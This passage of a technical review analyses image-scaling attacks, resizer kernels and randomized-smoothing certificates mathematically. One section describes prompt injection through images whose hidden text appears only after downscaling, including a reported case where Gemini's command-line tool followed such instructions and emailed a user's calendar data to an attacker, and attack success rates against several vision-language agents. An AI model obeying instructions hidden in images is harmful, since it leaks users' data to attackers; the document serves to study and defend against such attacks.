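A scaling attack gains 20·log₁₀(β‖A‖) decibels from the resizer, which is zero for block averaging. To replace the resized image, an attacker must change the raw image by at least as much per pixel as the replacement differs from the original resized image, however large the raw image is.

Quiring and colleagues tested this with two attacks they designed for area resizing. They needed new attacks because the standard method works on one row or column at a time, while their area resizers worked on whole blocks. The first attack spreads the change evenly over each block. The second alters as few pixels as possible, turning them fully white or black until the block's average reaches the target. Both attacks fooled the network in every case, but they largely overwrote the raw image, and parts of the hidden picture were visible every time. The average PSNR was 8.6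 dB for the first attack and 6.7 dB for the second, far below the 15 dB threshold below which they count an attack as failed.

If the amplification is 1, the first attack's PSNR should equal the baseline PSNR between two unrelated photographs. The measured 8.6 dB is within the range of baselines implied by Wang and colleagues' nearest-neighbour results, and close to the 7.8 dB expected for two images of uniformly random pixels. The attacker would have reached about 28.6 dB on the same photographs with a nearest-neighbour resizer at β = 10.

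The second attack does worse because concentrating a change in fewer pixels increases the mean squared change. To move a block's average by m, an attacker who alters a fraction f of its pixels has to move each by m/f, so the mean squared change grows from m² to m²/f. In most of the attack images, about half of the pixels changed, which would mean a 3 dB loss if every block were alike, but the measured loss was 1.9 dB. Blocks that need a large change contribute most to the mean square, and more than half of their pixels have to change, which probably explains the difference.

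Quiring and colleagues also made the attack easier by matching each hidden picture with the photograph whose shrunken version was closest to it, then keeping the 100 best pairs. The averages rose to 16 and 12 dB, but the hidden picture still showed. At 16 dB the change is 40 grey levels, so the improvement came from starting with a more similar picture, and the resizer again did not help. To reach 25 dB, the level of a strong match, the two shrunken pictures would have to differ by only 14 grey levels before the attack began.

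A person viewing the image from a distance also sees roughly the block averages, so an attacker who replaces them changes the picture for both the person and the network.

Pillow's antialiased bilinear resizer was similarly resistant to attack. The standard attack produced the target class for 87% of image pairs and found no solution for the rest, and participants in the user study always noticed the hidden picture. Quiring and colleagues then tried to make the attack less visible at β between 4 and 5. They let the attack change two pixels freely in each optimisation step and the others by at most 10 grey levels, but it failed on all 120 pairs. The two pixels with the most weight in the kernel account for at most 44% of the total along one axis, so even turning them black or white often cannot change the sum enough.

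Block averaging still allows small adversarial perturbations. If a root-mean-square change of 1 grey level on the resized tensor flips the label, an attacker can produce that change by altering the raw image by the same root-mean-square amount, as long as no pixel has to go past black or white.

### Blur, running time and attack traces

Quiring and colleagues warn that equal weights can blur an image and remove structure that a network needs to recognise objects. Pillow's documentation gives the box and bilinear filters one star each for downscaling quality, compared with three for bicubic and four for Lanczos.

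Averaging is also slower, since at β = 5 it reads 25 times as many pixels as nearest-neighbour. Pillow's developers warned users of this when they widened its bilinear kernel, and suggested nearest-neighbour to anyone satisfied with the old quality. The delay hardly matters for a large network. Quiring and colleagues found that even their median filter ran almost ten times faster than a single pass through VGG19, but they note that reading every pixel may be too slow for some real-time systems.

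The last drawback of averaging is that it leaves traces of attacks prepared for a different resizer. If someone hides a wolf for nearest-neighbour resizing at β = 5 and the system averages instead, the altered pixels still make up 4% of each block, and the resized picture shows the sheep with a faint wolf over it. Quiring and colleagues found that these traces were too weak to make the network predict the hidden picture's class, but it did not always predict the original class either. In Lohn's experiment, at β ≈ 6.7, antialiasing left a trace of about 8% of the hidden photograph's contrast, and Inception's accuracy on the visible photographs was about five percentage points lower than on clean ones.

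A certificate would not normally cover such traces. The full attack moves the resized tensor by about 144 in ℓ2 norm. Averaging at β = 5 reduces this to 144/25 ≈ 5.8, which is more than eleven times a certified radius of 0.5. The trace would fall within that radius only if β were about 17 or more, which means a raw image of at least roughly 3,800 pixels a side.

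## Bicubic and Lanczos resizing

Averaging blurs a picture slightly. Bicubic and Lanczos resizing keep edges sharper by giving some raw pixels negative weight, so a bright pixel near the edge of the kernel darkens the resized pixel. The textbook chapter *Resampling* compares the effect to unsharp masking, a standard way to sharpen photographs by exaggerating the contrast between a pixel and its surroundings.

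The exaggeration can push values outside their original range. ONNX is a file format for moving networks between frameworks. In a test case from ONNX's *Resize*, a cubic kernel enlarges a 4 × 4 grid of the numbers 1 to 16, and two opposite corners come out as 0.47 and 16.53. With non-negative weights, every output would stay between 1 and 16.

Bicubic and Lanczos resizing amplify an attacker's change in the same way, so an ℓ∞ certificate has a smaller radius on the raw image than on the downscaled one. With nearest-neighbour, bilinear and area resizing, the radius carries over unchanged.

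### The bicubic kernel at β = 4

The bicubic kernel gives a raw pixel at distance x from the kernel's centre the weight

k(x) = (a + 2)|x|³ − (a + 3)|x|² + 1 for |x| ≤ 1,

k(x) = a(|x| − 1)(|x| − 2)² for 1 < |x| < 2,

and zero beyond that. The parameter a is negative and sets how far the kernel dips below zero. ONNX lists −0.75 for PyTorch's own resizer and −0.5 for some versions of TensorFlow. Pillow's *Resample.c*, the source file that does the library's resizing, also uses −0.5.

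At β = 4 a fixed-width kernel with aligned pixel centres lands midway between two raw pixels. The four pixels it covers are at distances 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their weights are

```
a = −0.5     −0.0625    0.5625    0.5625   −0.0625
a = −0.75    −0.09375   0.59375   0.59375  −0.09375
```

Suppose the attacker can change each raw pixel by up to 4 grey levels. Raising all four pixels along one axis by 4 raises the resized pixel by 4. With a = −0.5, raising the inner two and lowering the outer two raises it by 4 × 1.25 = 5, because the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.25. Over both axes the factor is 1.25² = 1.5625, so the resized pixel moves by 6.25. At β = 4 each resized pixel has its own 4 × 4 block of raw pixels, so the attacker can move every pixel of the resized tensor by this much at once, each in either direction.

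With a = −0.75, the absolute values of the weights sum to 1.375 per axis and about 1.89 over both axes. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255, or 8 grey levels, on the downscaled image therefore covers perturbations of only up to about 4.2/255 on the raw image. With a = −0.5, it covers up to 5.1/255.

No other raw size does worse for the fixed-width kernel. If its centre lies a fraction s of the way from one raw pixel to the next, the two outer weights are a·s(1 − s)² and a·s²(1 − s), which add up to a·s(1 − s). All four weights add up to 1, so their absolute values add up to

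1 + 2|a|·s(1 − s).

This is largest at s = 1/2, the midway case. Someone who doesn't control the size of incoming images can therefore divide an ℓ∞ certificate by 1.89 for PyTorch's kernel, or by 1.5625 for a = −0.5, to get a radius that holds at every β.

### Even and odd scale factors

In ℓ2 the same kernels have norms below 1 at β = 4. The rows of L don't overlap at this scale, so ‖A‖ = ‖L‖² is the sum of the squared weights in one row. This sum is 2(0.5625² + 0.0625²) ≈ 0.64 for a = −0.5 and about 0.72 for a = −0.75. An ℓ2 certificate of radius ε on the downscaled image therefore gives a radius on the raw image of 1.56ε for a = −0.5 and 1.38ε for a = −0.75.

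Like the bilinear resizer, the bicubic one copies single pixels when β is odd, because the formula gives weight 1 at distance 0 and 0 at distances 1 and 2. All the norms are then 1. For a = −0.5, enlarging the raw image from 896 to 1120 pixels a side (β = 4 to β = 5) lowers the ℓ2 radius from 1.56ε to ε and raises the ℓ∞ radius from 0.64ε to ε. Whoever supplies the image can choose the size that suits the kind of change they intend to make.

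Lanczos kernels start from the sinc function, sin(πx)/(πx), which *Resampling* describes as ideal except that it is infinitely wide. Multiplying it by a second, broader sinc makes it fade to zero after a few pixels. The result is again 1 at distance 0 and 0 at every other whole-number distance, so OpenCV's eight-pixel Lanczos kernel also copies single pixels at odd β. Midway between pixels, its weights alternate in sign (about 0.619, −0.166, 0.060 and −0.013 on each side), and their absolute values add up to 1.71.

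The next table is for β = 8, where every fixed-width kernel is centered midway between pixels and no two of the kernel's placements overlap. The last column gives 20·log₁₀(β‖A‖), the gain in peak signal-to-noise ratio that a scaling attack gets from the resizer, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

| Fixed-width kernel | Raw pixels read | ‖A‖ in ℓ∞ | Raw ℓ∞ radius for a certificate of 8 grey levels | ‖A‖ in ℓ2 | Attacker's gain |
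|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1.6% | 1 | 8 | 1 | 18.1 dB |
| Bilinear | 6.3% | 1 | 8 | 0.50 | 12.0 dB |
| Bicubic, a = −0.5 | 25% | 1.56 | 5.1 | 0.64 | 14.2 dB |
| Bicubic, a = −0.75 | 25% | 1.89 | 4.2 | 0.72 | 15.2 dB |
| Lanczos, 8 pixels wide | 100% | 2.94 | 2.7 | 0.83 | 16.4 dB |

The Lanczos kernel uses every raw pixel here, yet the attacker loses only 1.6 dB compared with nearest-neighbour resizing. The share of pixels used is therefore a poor measure of safety when the weights are very unequal. Quiring and colleagues similarly trace scaling attacks to the sparsity of pixels with high weight, which matters even when the resizer uses every pixel.

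Bicubic resizing at β = 4 weights the pixels in each 4 × 4 block unevenly. With a = −0.5, the four central pixels have a combined weight of 1.27 and the other twelve have −0.27. To raise a resized pixel by 100 grey levels with the smallest ℓ2 change, the attacker raises the four central pixels by 77, lowers the eight non-corner edge pixels by 8.6 and raises the corners by 1. The block's average, which is roughly what a person sees from a distance, rises by only 15, compared with 25 under bilinear resizing.

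### Antialiased kernels

An antialiased resizer stretches the kernel by β. This is off by default in ONNX, but Pillow always does it when shrinking an image with these filters.

The sum for the fixed-width kernel also gives the ℓ∞ norm of the stretched one. After stretching, neighbouring raw pixels are 1/β apart on the kernel's own scale. Taking every β-th pixel picks out the weights of an unstretched kernel at one offset s, divided by β. The whole row consists of β such groups at evenly spaced offsets, so its absolute sum is the average of 1 + 2|a|·s(1 − s) over those offsets. For large β the average of s(1 − s) approaches 1/6, and the absolute sum approaches

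1 + |a|/3.

With a = −0.5 this is 7/6, or about 1.17 per axis, and about 1.36 over both axes. The limit is accurate even at small β, where the value over both axes is 1.37 at β = 4 and 1.35 at β = 5. A certificate of 8 grey levels therefore guarantees about 5.9 on the raw image, which is more than the 5.1 for the fixed-width kernel at β = 4 but less than the 8 for averaging.

For ℓ2, the inequality ‖L‖₂² ≤ ‖L‖₁·‖L‖∞ also requires the column sums. A raw pixel a fraction t of the way between two kernel centres has a total absolute weight of (1 + 2|a|·t(1 − t))/β, which is at most 1.25/β. Multiplying this by the row-sum bound of 7/6 gives ‖A‖ ≤ 1.46/β, which guarantees a raw radius of about 0.69βε.

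The inequality gives a loose bound here because it ignores the signs of the weights and uses only their absolute values. Ignoring border effects, the true norm approaches 1/β, the smallest possible for any resizer, because this kernel passes on uniform brightening most strongly and weakens every finer pattern. With Pillow's border handling, shrinking 1120 pixels to 224 gives ‖A‖ ≈ 0.203, so the raw radius is 4.9ε, compared with 3.4ε from the inequality and 5ε for block averaging.

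Pillow's Lanczos kernel has two negative dips and, further out, two small positive humps. The absolute values of its weights sum to about 1.36 per axis for large β. Its ℓ2 norm is slightly above the minimum because it passes some moderately fine patterns slightly more strongly than uniform brightening.

| Antialiased kernel, large β | ‖A‖ in ℓ∞ | Raw ℓ∞ radius for a certificate of 8 grey levels | ‖A‖ in ℓ2, apart from the borders |
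|---|---|---|---|
| Block average or bilinear | 1 | 8 | 1/β |
| Bicubic, a = −0.5 | 1.36 | 5.9 | 1/β |
| Lanczos, three lobes | 1.85 | 4.3 | about 1.03/β |

A sharper kernel helps an attacker who wants fine detail. To produce a checkerboard of ±10 grey levels in the resized tensor at β = 5, the attacker must change the raw image by a root-mean-square of about 21 grey levels with the bicubic kernel, compared with 28 with the bilinear kernel.

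### Clipping

A resizer with negative weights can produce values outside the 0–255 range of an 8-bit image. At β = 4 with a = −0.5, a row of raw pixels with values 0, 255, 255 and 0 gives 1.125 × 255 ≈ 287. Pillow replaces anything above 255 with 255 and anything below 0 with 0. For 8-bit images it does this after both the horizontal and the vertical pass, so the full resize is no longer exactly multiplication by the matrix A.

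The raw radius remains valid after clipping. Clipping moves each value to the nearest point from 0 to 255, which never increases the difference between two values. For example, 287 and 250 differ by 37 before clipping and by 5 after it. Clipping therefore cannot increase the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm of the difference between two resized images. Each pass can enlarge a difference by at most a factor of its operator norm, so the product ‖L‖·‖R‖ still bounds how much the two passes together can enlarge it.

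Clipping can make more raw changes harmless because it removes the part of a change that pushes a value past white. But Pillow also rounds values to whole grey levels in the same step, which can enlarge a tiny difference to a whole grey level.

### Scaling attacks on Pillow

Based on the antialiased norms, a scaling attack should gain almost nothing from Pillow's bicubic resizer, just as it gains nothing from averaging. Experiments by Quiring and colleagues are consistent with this. Their standard attack on Pillow's bicubic resizer made the network predict the hidden picture's class, but participants in the user study noticed the hidden picture in every attack image they saw, as they had with bilinear resizing. Quiring and colleagues left out Lanczos because it gave results comparable to bicubic.

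The adapted attack can change two pixels freely and the others by at most 10 grey levels. It failed on all 120 pairs with the bilinear resizer and succeeded on one (0.83%) with the bicubic resizer, but that image showed obvious traces of the hidden picture.

This attack is only slightly stronger under bicubic weights than under bilinear ones. At β = 4, the two heaviest pixels hold 48% of the total weight along one axis, compared with 44% for bilinear. Turning two mid-grey pixels fully white moves the weighted sum by about 61 grey levels under bicubic, and the small changes to the other pixels add at most 7. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 95 grey levels root-mean-square, so the attack can't produce many of the required values. The test doesn't rule out a better trade-off between the number of altered pixels and the size of the changes, but the ℓ2 norm limits how much any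 such trade-off could gain.

### Hidden instructions in vision-language systems

Since 2025, work on scaling attacks has shifted from image classifiers to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. The attacker usually aims for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the model's input so that it follows them as if they came from the user.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes images that look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions when a system shrinks them. In the main demonstration, a user gave such an image to Google's Gemini command-line tool, and the model followed the hidden instructions and emailed data from the user's calendar to the attacker. The theft depended on both the resizer and the tool's configuration, which approved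 every action by the connected service without asking the user. The company reports that the attack also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark.

These demonstrations show that the attack works on real products, but Trail of Bits does not publish success rates or say which resizer each product used. Its testers had to identify each system's resizer before they could attack the system. Their worked example targets OpenCV's bicubic resizer, which uses a fixed-width kernel, by brightening the heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of a picture. The uneven weights at β = 4 make this possible.

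*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports success rates for an attack on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack perturbs a large image, sends it to the model, scores the reply and adjusts the perturbation, for up to 50 rounds. A simple search that keeps only improvements succeeded in 87 of 100 trials, and a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of perturbations, succeeded in 91. The abstract instead gives 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt, but the results section contains no experiment behind the 32.1% figure.

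It is unclear how much of this success depends on resizing. The trials used 20 images, and Zeeshan and Satti report no control in which the model receives the same images without shrinking. The success rate varied only from 86% to 92% across nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, although these resizers can have very different norms. An ordinary adversarial perturbation that works at any size could produce the same pattern. The average size of the perturbations was 7% to 8% of full brightness, or 18 to 22 grey levels root-mean-square. This corresponds to about 21 to 23 dB, below the 25 dB that Quiring and colleagues count as a strong match. Nobody tested whether people noticed the changes.

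### Images that read differently at two sizes

The clearest evidence on antialiased resizing comes from *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. A generator creates each image from scratch as a heavily textured scene, such as dense foliage or a pile of clothing, whose light and dark areas follow the letters of a short instruction. The researchers shrink each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels with a Lanczos filter (β = 8) and ask a model to describe both versions, including any text. An attack succeeds if the model reports the instruction at 64 pixels but not at 512.

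The researchers finalized a set of 300 images before showing any to the four models. Success rates were 60.3% for GPT-4o, 57.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 62.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus and 54.3% for Gemini-3-Flash, an average of 58.75%. An existing generator that hides patterns in scenes averaged 41.1% without the study's additional training. The effect weakened quickly when the researchers shrank the same images less.

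| Size after shrinking | β | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

The researchers chose 64 pixels as a stress test and do not claim that deployed systems shrink images that far. They also use the model's answer to decide whether an instruction counts as hidden, so a person may be able to read it in the full-size image.

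This attack does not require the resizer to skip pixels. Any raw image is the sum of a coarse part, which survives shrinking, and fine texture, most of which lies in the null space of A. Here the coarse part contains the letters, and the texture interferes with the model's recognition of them at full size. A resizer that averages well removes the texture and leaves the letters. At β = 8 the raw image has 64 values for every value in the resized image, so many different textures can be added without changing the resized image.

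Changing the kernel should therefore make little difference, and a separate experiment on 100 images confirmed this. With the open model Qwen2.5-VL, the attack succeeded on 68% of the images without a defence and on 67% with one, whether the defence was area resampling, a median filter or a Gaussian blur. Antialiasing prevents an attacker from controlling the downscaled image through a few pixels, but it can't ensure that an image means the same thing at both sizes.

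A certificate would not do so either, and none of the systems in these studies had one. A certificate on the 64 × 64 tensor would cover other tensors close to it, but it would not constrain the model's output on the 512 × 512 version, which is a different input. This attack also has no clean original from which to measure a raw change δ.

A model that can read a hidden instruction does not necessarily follow it. When the researchers placed the images on a web page and let AI agents operate it, Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden text in 67.7% of runs and took an action that helped the attacker in 4.0%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.3% and 3.7%. With images from the comparison generator, Gemini-3-Flash took such actions in 2.3% of runs and GPT-4o in 1.7%.

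The defence that helped most was the researchers' detector, ScaleGuard, which reads the image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, and rejects it if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 images and rejected none of 70 clean ones. After the attacker retrained the generator against ScaleGuard for one round, the success rate was 42.5% without the detector and 15.0% with it. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, where shrinking is unavoidable, always showing the user the image that the model receives.

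## Smoothing noise added before or after resizing

A certificate from randomized smoothing applies to the array that receives the noise. If a system adds noise to the resized tensor, the certified radius ε must be converted to ε/‖A‖ to apply to the raw image. If the system adds noise to the raw image and then resizes each noisy copy, the radius applies to the raw image directly. For sampling, and for block averaging with whole-number β, both placements give exactly the same guarantee. With overlapping kernels the guarantees differ, and noise added to the raw image is usually easier for the network to handle.

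### The smoothing theorem

Let f be a base classifier, meaning any function that gives a label to a single array. The smoothed classifier g labels x with whichever class f returns most often for x + η, where η is Gaussian noise that has standard deviation σ in every value, independently. Cohen and colleagues prove that if f returns the winning label with probability p > 1/2, then

g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

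Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability p into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, 1 for 0.84, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The proof looks for the base classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that return the winning label with probability p. That classifier splits the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Along any one direction the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving the input by δ towards it lowers the winning probability to

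Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. Large radii therefore need strong noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while σ = 1.00 gave 44% ordinary accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at radius 3.

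The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f may include a resizer.

### Proposition 7

Cohen and colleagues use this freedom in their Proposition 7, which puts 2 × 2 averaging in front of an existing smoothed classifier. If the base classifier f′ takes small images as input, the noise on them has standard deviation σ′, and the winning label has probability p, then the certified radius on the small image is σ′Φ⁻¹(p).

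Now define a base classifier for images twice as wide and twice as high, f(x) = f′(Ax), where A averages each 2 × 2 block. Smooth it with noise of standard deviation σ = 2σ′. Each averaged pixel then contains a quarter of the sum of four independent noise values, and its variance is

(1/16) · 4 · (2σ′)² = σ′².

No two blocks share a pixel, so the averaged noise is also independent from one small pixel to the next. This is exactly the noise that f′ received before. The same label therefore wins with the same probability p, and the theorem gives a radius of 2σ′Φ⁻¹(p) on the large image, twice the old one. (The printed proof writes 2σ and σ for the two noise levels where its own definitions call for σ and σ′.)

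The same argument works for any whole-number β. An average of β² independent values with standard deviation βσ′ has standard deviation σ′, so the raw radius is βσ′Φ⁻¹(p), which equals βε. The operator norm of block averaging is 1/β, so the conversion rule also gives βε.

With β = 5, σ′ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32 on the resized tensor and 1.60 on the raw image. The raw noise has a standard deviation of 1.25, which is more than the full range from black to white. That much noise makes a single raw pixel useless, but the average of 25 pixels is still usable because its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25.

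### The part of a raw change that counts

For a general resize matrix A, noise η added to the raw image reaches the network as Aη, which has covariance matrix σ²AAᵀ. The diagonal entries are the noise variances of the resized pixels, and the off-diagonal entries are the covariances between the noise in different resized pixels.

The theorem certifies every raw change shorter than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). But the classifier sees only Ax, which allows a stronger statement. Any raw change splits into two perpendicular parts, δ = Pδ + n, where n lies in the null space of A and Pδ lies in the row space, the set of all combinations of the rows of A. The matrix P = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A carries out this projection if the rows of A are linearly independent. Since An = 0, the network receives the same distribution of noisy tensors for x + δ as for x + Pδ. The smoothed classifier therefore gives both the same label, and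 the certificate covers

every δ with ‖Pδ‖ < R.

When the resizer averages the eight-pixel row in blocks of four, P replaces each value of δ with the mean of its block. The change (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) has length 2, but its projection, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0), has length 1. A certificate with R = 1.5 therefore covers this change, even though the change lies outside the ball of radius 1.5. If the resizer samples the third and seventh pixels instead, P keeps those two values of δ and sets the rest to zero.

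This is consistent with another theorem by Cohen and colleagues, that Gaussian smoothing can't certify any set larger than the ball, because that theorem assumes that only the class probabilities of f are known. To prove it, they construct, for each δ beyond the ball, a classifier with a boundary perpendicular to δ. If δ has a part in the null space, that classifier has to use information that the resizer discards, which a classifier behind the resizer cannot do. Pfrommer and colleagues obtain the same kind of region by adding their noise after the projection. They note that the geometry carries over to certificates in other norms, such as ℓ1.

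### When the two placements agree

Suppose AAᵀ = s²I, where I is the identity matrix and s is the common singular value of A. Raw noise of standard deviation σ then reaches the network as independent noise of standard deviation sσ, as if the system had added it after resizing, so the probability p is the same in both cases. Noise on the resized tensor certifies every δ with ‖Aδ‖ < sσΦ⁻¹(p). Because ‖Aδ‖ = s‖Pδ‖, this condition is equivalent to ‖Pδ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

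Nearest-neighbour resizing meets this condition with s = 1, block averaging with whole-number β meets it with s = 1/β, and fixed-width bilinear resizing at even β meets it with s = 1/2.

When fixed-width bilinear resizing shrinks an image from 1024 to 224 pixels, its kernels never overlap, so independent noise on the raw pixels stays independent on the resized pixels. The noise level still varies between resized pixels, because kernels at different offsets average out different amounts of noise. Raw noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 reaches the network with a standard deviation between 0.25 and 0.43, depending on the resized pixel.

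Overlapping kernels also make the noise in the resized pixels correlated. For the eight-pixel row, Pillow's bilinear weights turn raw noise with a standard deviation of 1 into noise with a standard deviation of 0.45 in each of the two resized pixels, with a correlation of 0.28 between them. Noise that brightens both pixels together is therefore stronger than noise that brightens one and darkens the other.

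*ANCER* (2021) gives the certificate for Gaussian noise with any invertible covariance Σ. The certificate measures a change t by √(tᵀΣ⁻¹t), so the certified region is an ellipsoid that reaches furthest in the directions with the most noise. For practical reasons, the paper then covers only independent noise with a different strength in each value. A resizer with overlapping kernels needs the general form, with Σ = σ²AAᵀ. Setting t = Aδ gives √(tᵀΣ⁻¹t) = ‖Pδ‖/σ, which recovers the projection result.

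Reducing the certified ellipsoid to a ball loses most of the guarantee. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) states that when noise has a different strength in each value, the largest ball inside the certified region depends on the weakest noise. For example, antialiased bilinear resizing at β = 5 has singular values from 0.072 to about 0.2. Computing the largest ball on the resized tensor and then dividing its radius by ‖A‖ gives 0.36R on the raw image, whereas the theorem gives R.

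The next table compares the placements at β = 5. The middle column is the noise that reaches the network when the system adds noise of standard deviation 1.25 to the raw image. The last column is 1.25‖A‖, the independent noise that the system would have to add after resizing to prove the same raw radius at the same p.

| Resizer | Noise per resized pixel, added before | Noise per resized pixel, added after |
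|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Block average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Antialiased bilinear | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Antialiased bicubic | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With the antialiased kernels, adding noise after resizing puts the same noise in the image as adding it before, plus extra noise in the finer patterns. This extra noise will usually lower p. If p were equal, though, the certificate for noise added after resizing would reach up to 2.8 times further against fine patterns under the bilinear kernel. The shortest distance out of the region would still be the same, so adding noise before resizing gives no advantage to an attacker who can choose the direction, and it makes the network's task easier.

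The network needs training on the noise it will receive. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy falls when the training noise differs in strength from that noise, especially when it is too weak. An antialiased resizer also makes noise look more like soft blotches than grain, and a network trained on grain may handle it less well. The certificate stays valid despite such a mismatch, but p may fall.

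If the resizer is linear, the program doesn't have to resize 100,000 noisy copies of a large photograph, which would be slow. It can instead draw independent noise at 224 × 224, multiply it on each side by the matrix square root of LLᵀ, scale it by σ and add it to the resized tensor. This noise has covariance σ²AAᵀ, the same as noise added to the raw image and then resized, so the certificate applies to the raw image.

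For a nonlinear step such as the median filter that Quiring and colleagues designed, the noise has to be added before it. The filter then becomes part of f, and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) holds with no need to calculate a norm.

### Does a higher resolution allow a larger radius?

Cohen and colleagues present Proposition 7 as the rigorous version of their argument that higher resolutions allow larger radii. They illustrate the argument with a photograph of a hummingbird with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to make out at 224 × 224 pixels but not at 56 × 56.

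Two papers from the following year prove limits that seem to point the other way. They concern the ℓk norms, where the size of a change is the kth root of the sum of its values' kth powers, and ℓ∞ is the limit for large k. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, show that for k > 2 and fixed noise, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to

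1/d^(1/2 − 1/k),

where d is the number of values in the image. For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d. For ℓ2 the exponent is zero, and there is no loss.

Their proof considers a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all d pixel values. Brightening every value by c moves the sum by dc, while independent noise moves it by only about σ√d because positive and negative errors partly cancel. Changing each value by about σ/√d is therefore enough to change the label. The ℓ∞ size of this change shrinks as the image grows, but its ℓ2 size stays at about σ.

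This result covers noise that is independent and identically distributed across the values. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allow any noise distribution. They prove that if the noise guarantees a given ℓ∞ radius for every possible base classifier, its variance in 99% of the values must grow at least in proportion to d. They conclude that as d grows, the noise will eventually overwhelm the image. Using Gaussian smoothing and dividing the certified ℓ2 radius by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do in ℓ∞. To certify 8 grey levels this way at 224 × 224 with p = 0.99, σ would have to be 5.2, over five times the range from black to white.

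In response to the resolution argument, Kumar and colleagues accept that the ℓ∞ radius stays constant if the variance can grow with d while p stays the same. They also tested the argument by training separate networks on CIFAR-10 at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels with σ = 0.12. The certified radii grew with resolution even for k > 2, because the networks' gain in accuracy on noisy images outweighed the loss from the larger d.

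But they call the set-up artificial and argue that in practice people use higher resolutions for tasks they couldn't do well at lower ones. An ImageNet tensor has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. At σ = 0.25, the ℓ2 radii for ImageNet were not substantially larger, so the ℓ∞ radii were smaller by a factor of nearly √49 = 7. This fits the results of Cohen and colleagues, who certified 49% of ImageNet pictures and 42% of CIFAR-10 pictures at ℓ2 radius 0.5 with the same noise.

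ImageNet and CIFAR-10 differ in their number of classes (1,000 and ten) as well as their resolution, so comparing them gives good evidence about what to expect from a larger dataset but weak evidence about what happens to one picture at two sizes. Resizing produces one picture at two sizes, and the network already does its task from the smaller one. The premise of Cohen and colleagues therefore holds by construction when the resizer averages pixels. It fails with nearest-neighbour resizing, because noise added to the raw image reaches the network at full strength however large that image is.

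Proposition 7 is also consistent with the proven limits. For a raw image with β² times as many pixels as the resized tensor, it multiplies the noise variance by β², which is exactly the growth that Blum and colleagues require for a constant ℓ∞ radius. Their warning that noise would drown out the image applies when the extra pixels don't repeat information already in the others.

### Dual randomized smoothing

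Xia and colleagues argue that smoothing suffers from high dimension even in ℓ2, with a limit that falls as 1/√d. This is compatible with the exemption for ℓ2, because the limit does not fall if the noise per pixel stays fixed. The limit they quote is (5/√d)·r, where r is the radius of a ball that contains slightly more than a share p of the noise. Gaussian noise in d values has a total length of about σ√d, so r grows in proportion to √d and the limit stays at about 5σ. Their graph shows a decline because they set σ = 1/√d, which makes the noise in each pixel weaker as the image grows.

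The method itself doesn't depend on that argument. In every 2 × 2 block, one sub-image takes the two pixels on one diagonal and the other takes the remaining two. Each sub-image comes from a sampling matrix with norm 1, but together they read every pixel exactly once. A raw change δ therefore splits into δ₁ and δ₂ with

‖δ‖² = ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖².

The system adds up the class probabilities from the two sub-images, each under noise of standard deviation σ. Let the winning class have probabilities p₁ and p₂. By the smoothing theorem, δ₁ can lower Φ⁻¹(p₁) by at most ‖δ₁‖/σ, and the same holds for δ₂. To change the label, the attacker has to bring the sum of the two probabilities down to 1 or less, which means bringing Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂) down to zero. This requires

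‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The shortest such change is divided equally between the two sub-images, so the certified radius is

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The combined radius can be positive even if one sub-image would have no certificate on its own. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.45, the second sub-image would have none, but the combined radius is 0.27.

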